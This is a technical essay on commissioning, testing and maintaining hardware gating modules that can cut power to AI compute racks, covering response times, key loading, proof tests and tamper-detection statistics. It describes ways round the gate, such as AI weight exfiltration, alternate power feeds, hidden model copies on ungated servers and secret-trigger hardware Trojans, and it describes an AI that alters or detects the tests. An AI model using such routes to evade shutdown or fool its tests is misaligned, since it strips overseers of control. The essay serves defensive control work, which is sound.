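*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists verifying that new AI chips have governance mechanisms built to specification. The specification must be precise enough for a test to show when a device doesn't meet it. Following IEC, the regulator and operator would write down what counts as a safe state, how fast the gate must reach it, how many false stops they will tolerate, and who may restart the racks.

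Response time includes everything between the first sign of trouble and the shutdown:

response time = detection + decision + delivery of the command + switching

Engineers compare this total with the time available before harm occurs. Suppose the danger is that an AI system copies its own weights to an outside computer. One terabyte of weights is 8,000 gigabits, so sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

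The people responding to an alert are usually much slower than the electronics. In simulations by Ma and Forzani, a throttled GPU settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they used the full 30 minutes, the weights in this example would already have been copied out, however fast the switch was. The operator could cut the outside connection as soon as an alert arrives, or limit it permanently to one gigabit per second, which would stretch the copying to more than two hours.

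### The factory test

The tester picks a finished module at random and records the hash of its firmware, because the test results apply only to that firmware version. The supplier then sends the module valid and invalid commands, heats and cools it, disables individual components, and cuts and restores its power. The factory is a good place for these tests because a fault there cannot damage the cluster.

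The IEC lets engineers count a factory test of the processor towards the site test, but they must still test the whole chain after installation. The buyer of a gating device should give the factory results less weight, because someone could alter the modules on the way to the data centre.

### Binding each module to its rack

The identity check does not show that a rack depends on its module, so the tester has to establish this separately.

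The simplest link is electrical. Many racks have two power feeds and a backup battery, and the installers must put all three under the module's control. The tester traces the cables, photographs and seals the connections, and then unplugs each module to confirm that its rack stops.

Cryptography can make the link harder to bypass. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the connections between AI chips to verify which chips belong to a cluster and, if regulations allow it, to limit how many can work together. A gating module could use the idea as follows:

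1. The tester challenges every GPU in the rack and records its public key.
2. The tester loads the list of keys into the module, which signs the list with its factory key.
3. The module sends the listed GPUs part of the key they need to encrypt messages to one another.
4. The module changes that part every few minutes, so the GPUs lose contact with each other if someone removes the module.

If an operator rewired the rack's power, the GPUs would still be unable to work together. The tester checks this by swapping two modules between racks and moving one GPU to a rack without a gate. None of the affected GPUs should be able to join a shared job.

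The scheme needs GPUs that reject unencrypted connections, and O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted connections as one potential approach with open research questions. Until such GPUs are available, the binding depends on the wiring, the seals and regular inspection. Even with these GPUs, a model small enough to run on one GPU would need no connection to others, so the electrical link would still be necessary.

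### Loading the trigger keys

The modules hold two public keys, because stopping and restarting need different safeguards. One duty officer can order a stop, since gathering a quorum could take hours. Only a quorum can restart a rack or unlock the authoriser's HSM, which then signs the ten-minute permits automatically for the next month. A dishonest officer could therefore stop the cluster without cause, but a quorum could restart it.

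1. The key holders generate both key pairs in the authoriser's HSM and read out the fingerprints of the public keys.
2. The tester erases the keys used in the factory test and loads the new public keys into each module.
3. Each module returns the fingerprints, signed with its factory key, and the tester compares them on separate equipment.
4. The tester locks the keys so that only a quorum can change them.
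5. The tester sends a stop command signed with the old factory-test key, which the module must ignore.

Forzani's module would need a different method because it shares a secret key with its monitor. The authoriser's HSM should generate a separate secret for each module and encrypt it to a key that the module created internally. No courier or laptop then holds a readable copy, and someone who extracts the secret from one module can forge commands for only one rack.

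### Testing the installed gate

The tester puts each rack under a full computing load and causes one fault at a time. The time limits below are examples.

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Send a valid stop command | The rack loses power within two seconds and stays off |
| Send an old, forged or wrongly addressed command | The rack keeps running, and the module logs the attempt |
| Cut the module's own power, then restore it | The rack stops and stays off until a quorum restarts it |
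| Block all messages from the authoriser | An alarm sounds at once, and the rack stops when its permit expires |
| Flood the network with traffic, then send a stop command | The rack still stops within two seconds |
| Freeze the module's processor and press the emergency button | The rack stops |

These tests adapt IEC requirements. For instance, unless otherwise specified, a system that has shut down a plant must keep it shut down after a power cut, and operators must have a manual stop that bypasses the computer. The tester repeats each stop at least 20 times, timing it from the duty officer's order to the loss of power, and judges the gate by the slowest result.

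A module that stopped the rack only on command would also need a way to detect a cut wire. An earlier edition of the standard, IEC (2003), required engineers to ensure the integrity of such circuits. It gave the example of a small continuous current, too weak to trigger the shutdown but strong enough to reveal a break. The equivalent for a gate is a signed test message every minute, to which the module must send a signed reply.

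After testing individual racks, the tester stops half of them and then all 12. IEC warns that states that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. A sudden loss of the whole load might disturb the data centre's power or cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against housing important non-AI computers in the same data centre, since a shutdown would affect them too.

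#### Looking for a way around the gate

A module could report that its rack is off while the GPUs keep running on another power feed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confirming a shutdown by power draw, thermal imaging, cameras or physical inspection. The tester should bring power meters and connect them to every feed, including the batteries.

The AI system might also keep running on other machines. Starting before the test, the tester sends it a steady stream of questions from outside the data centre. If answers still arrive after all 12 racks have stopped, another copy is running. The tester then gives a team of hired attackers the operator's administrator passwords and a few days to restart the system without the authoriser's approval. The attackers might load a saved copy onto ungated servers, rent GPUs from a cloud company or run a smaller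 version on ordinary processors.

This search can reveal a route but cannot prove that no others exist. An operator could keep a secret copy elsewhere and leave it idle during the test. Even if the copy were running, measuring electricity use at other sites would provide weak evidence. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

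#### Counting false stops

Petrie acknowledges that flaws in security blocks could stop legitimate use of a chip. False stops also weaken security, because frequent ones give operators a reason to disconnect the gate.

The operator can measure the rate of false stops by running all 12 racks on ordinary, low-risk work for 30 days. If none occurs, the true rate is probably low, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is still about three false stops per 30 days, or about 36 a year. To support a limit of one a year, the trial would have to run for three years without a false stop. The regulator could instead accept a provisional limit and review the count each month.

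### Test tools that the AI system cannot influence

The AI system behind the gate should not write or run the software that tests the gate. Ma and Forzani describe an AI agent with broad access as an insider threat, because it may run in the same software as the controls meant to restrain it. If the AI system wrote the program that compares firmware hashes, it could make that program report a match for altered firmware. If it ran the tests, it would know when they were taking place and could behave differently.

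IEC requires users either to assess their development and test tools or to confirm the tools' output in another way. The tester can do both:

- People review the tools' source code and record its hash before the modules arrive.
- The tools run on the tester's own computers, which have no connection to the cluster.
- The tester gives them a spare module with the wrong firmware and an altered parts list, to confirm that they reject it.
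- A plain electricity meter confirms each shutdown independently of the software.

Using another AI model to write the tools would reduce the conflict of interest, but two models from the same developer might share a flaw. The comparison program is short enough for people to write and review.

After the tests, the tester removes every temporary setting, because an attacker could use a forgotten bypass in a gating module as a backdoor. IEC requires the same for the bypasses and overrides that engineers use during commissioning.

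### Proof tests after sign-off

A power switch can stick closed after months in the same position, and the operator would notice nothing until a stop command failed. Suppose such hidden faults develop at a rate *λ* of 2% a year and a test finds every fault. If the time between tests is *T*, the average chance that a module is broken when someone needs it is roughly:

average chance of failure = *λ* × *T* / 2

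With yearly tests this is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1%. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.08%. Testing three racks a week would cover all 12 in four weeks while the others kept working.

Real tests miss some faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives several reasons, including that a test may not check each redundant part in a system. If a module has two switches in series and one sticks closed, the other still cuts the power and the module passes, so the tester has to operate each switch separately.

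These gaps can matter more than the test interval. If monthly tests miss one hidden fault in ten, the missed faults accumulate and add an average of 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 1% over a ten-year life, which cancels most of the benefit of testing monthly instead of yearly. The formula also covers only random faults. A hardware Trojan that activates only on a secret signal will pass every proof test, so frequent testing does not reduce that risk.

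The tester should arrive unannounced for some proof tests and record the result before anyone makes repairs. If a module fails, its rack should stay off until a replacement has passed. The AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives is more lenient, because it would not count a technical defect as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

### When to commission again

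IEC requires engineers to analyse the effect of a change before making it, and to return to the earliest stage that the change affects. The same rule works for the gate:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Replacing a module with an inspected spare | Seal, identity and firmware checks, binding, key loading and all gate tests on that rack |
| Replacing a GPU | Its identity and firmware checks, the binding list and a stop test |
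| Updating the module's firmware | Approval of the new reference value, the factory tests on one spare, then firmware checks and all gate tests |
| Changing a trigger key | Key loading and the command tests |
| Adding a power feed, battery or network link | The search for a way around the gate |
| A tamper alarm or an unexplained loss of the module's keys | Everything, with a different module |
| Running a much more capable AI model | The response-time calculation and the search for a way around the gate |

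The procedure should be stricter than IEC 61511 about replacement parts. The standard exempts exact duplicates from its procedure for approving changes, which is reasonable when the danger is a worn-out part. But an attacker's substitute would look like an exact duplicate, so every replacement module needs its own checks.

Repeating the full procedure for an urgent security update takes days, and the old firmware remains vulnerable in the meantime. The operator could keep one spare module installed on a test rack. The tester would try the update there first, then update the other racks one at a time, keeping each off until it passed.

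### Combining the evidence

Suppose 1% of modules like these have been altered before delivery, and the checks together catch 90% of the altered ones without rejecting any good ones. Among 10,000 modules, 100 would be altered. The checks would catch 90 of them, and the other 10 would pass along with 9,900 good modules. The chance that a module that passed is an altered one is:

10 / (10 + 9,900) ≈ **0.1%**

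The result depends heavily on the assumed initial chance of tampering. If a government had targeted this data centre and that chance was 20%, passing the same checks would reduce it to about 2.4%.

False alarms make a rejection weaker evidence of tampering, though they hardly change what a pass means. If the checks also rejected 5% of the good modules, they would reject 495 good ones and 90 altered ones. Only 15% of the rejected modules would be altered, and staff who had seen many false alarms might start to overrule rejections.

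Adding another check that catches 90% of altered modules would cut the number that slip through from 10 in 10,000 (0.1%) to one (0.01%) only if the new check is equally good at catching the modules that the earlier checks missed. Suppose eight of the 10 missed modules contain a silent implant that the new check cannot detect either. Even if it catches the other two, eight remain, and the chance falls only to 0.08%.

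Safety engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. IEC does not regard a standby controller as independent of the main one, because the two share firmware and other parts that could make both fail together. In the procedure above, the identity check and the parts list both rely on the supplier's signatures, so a dishonest employee with access to the signing keys could defeat both. The factory and site tests both use known commands, so neither might reveal a Trojan with a secret trigger. Dismantling modules adds more assurance to either pair than another check of the same kind would, because different people do it and they look for different evidence.

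A skilled attacker would also choose an alteration that the published checks are unlikely to detect. The 90% catch rate might then fall close to zero, and a module that passed would still have close to the original 1% chance of having been tampered with. The calculation is more useful for comparing sets of checks than for deciding whether a particular module is safe.

### A modest and a demanding version

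The regulator can choose how much of the procedure to require based on who might want to defeat the gate. The delays below are rough estimates for these 12 racks.

| | Modest version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | A company avoiding rules or fees, or a thief who intercepts a parcel | A government, or an operator with expert help and months of access |
| Modules ordered | 15 | 20 |
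| Search for hidden changes | Weighing, photographs and X-rays where the maker permits them | Also a review of the chip's design, and five modules dismantled |
| Who tests | The operator, with an outside witness | The regulator's tester and two laboratories |
| Gate tests | All, on agreed dates | All, with hired attackers and unannounced repeats |
| Main costs | Three spares and staff time | A third more modules, outside specialists and about 30 days of microscope time |
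| Delay before the 30-day trial | About two weeks | About two months |

The estimate of microscope time assumes that each module has a security chip of four square millimetres and that the laboratories photograph only its lowest layer, at about six days per chip. Two laboratories with one microscope each would finish the five chips in about 18 days, because one of them would have three to photograph. The rest of the two months would be spent on transport, analysis and installation. A design review could take much longer, so it should finish before the operator places the order. Petrie expects outsiders to trust an off-switch only after a detailed investigation of its design, manufacture and key loading. The modest version mostly leaves out that investigation.

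Delay could cost more than the checks themselves. If each rack held 72 GPUs, each earning $3 an hour when in use, leaving all 12 racks idle for two months would cost about $3.7 million. The operator can avoid most of that by ordering the modules early, so that the laboratories finish testing them before the GPUs arrive.
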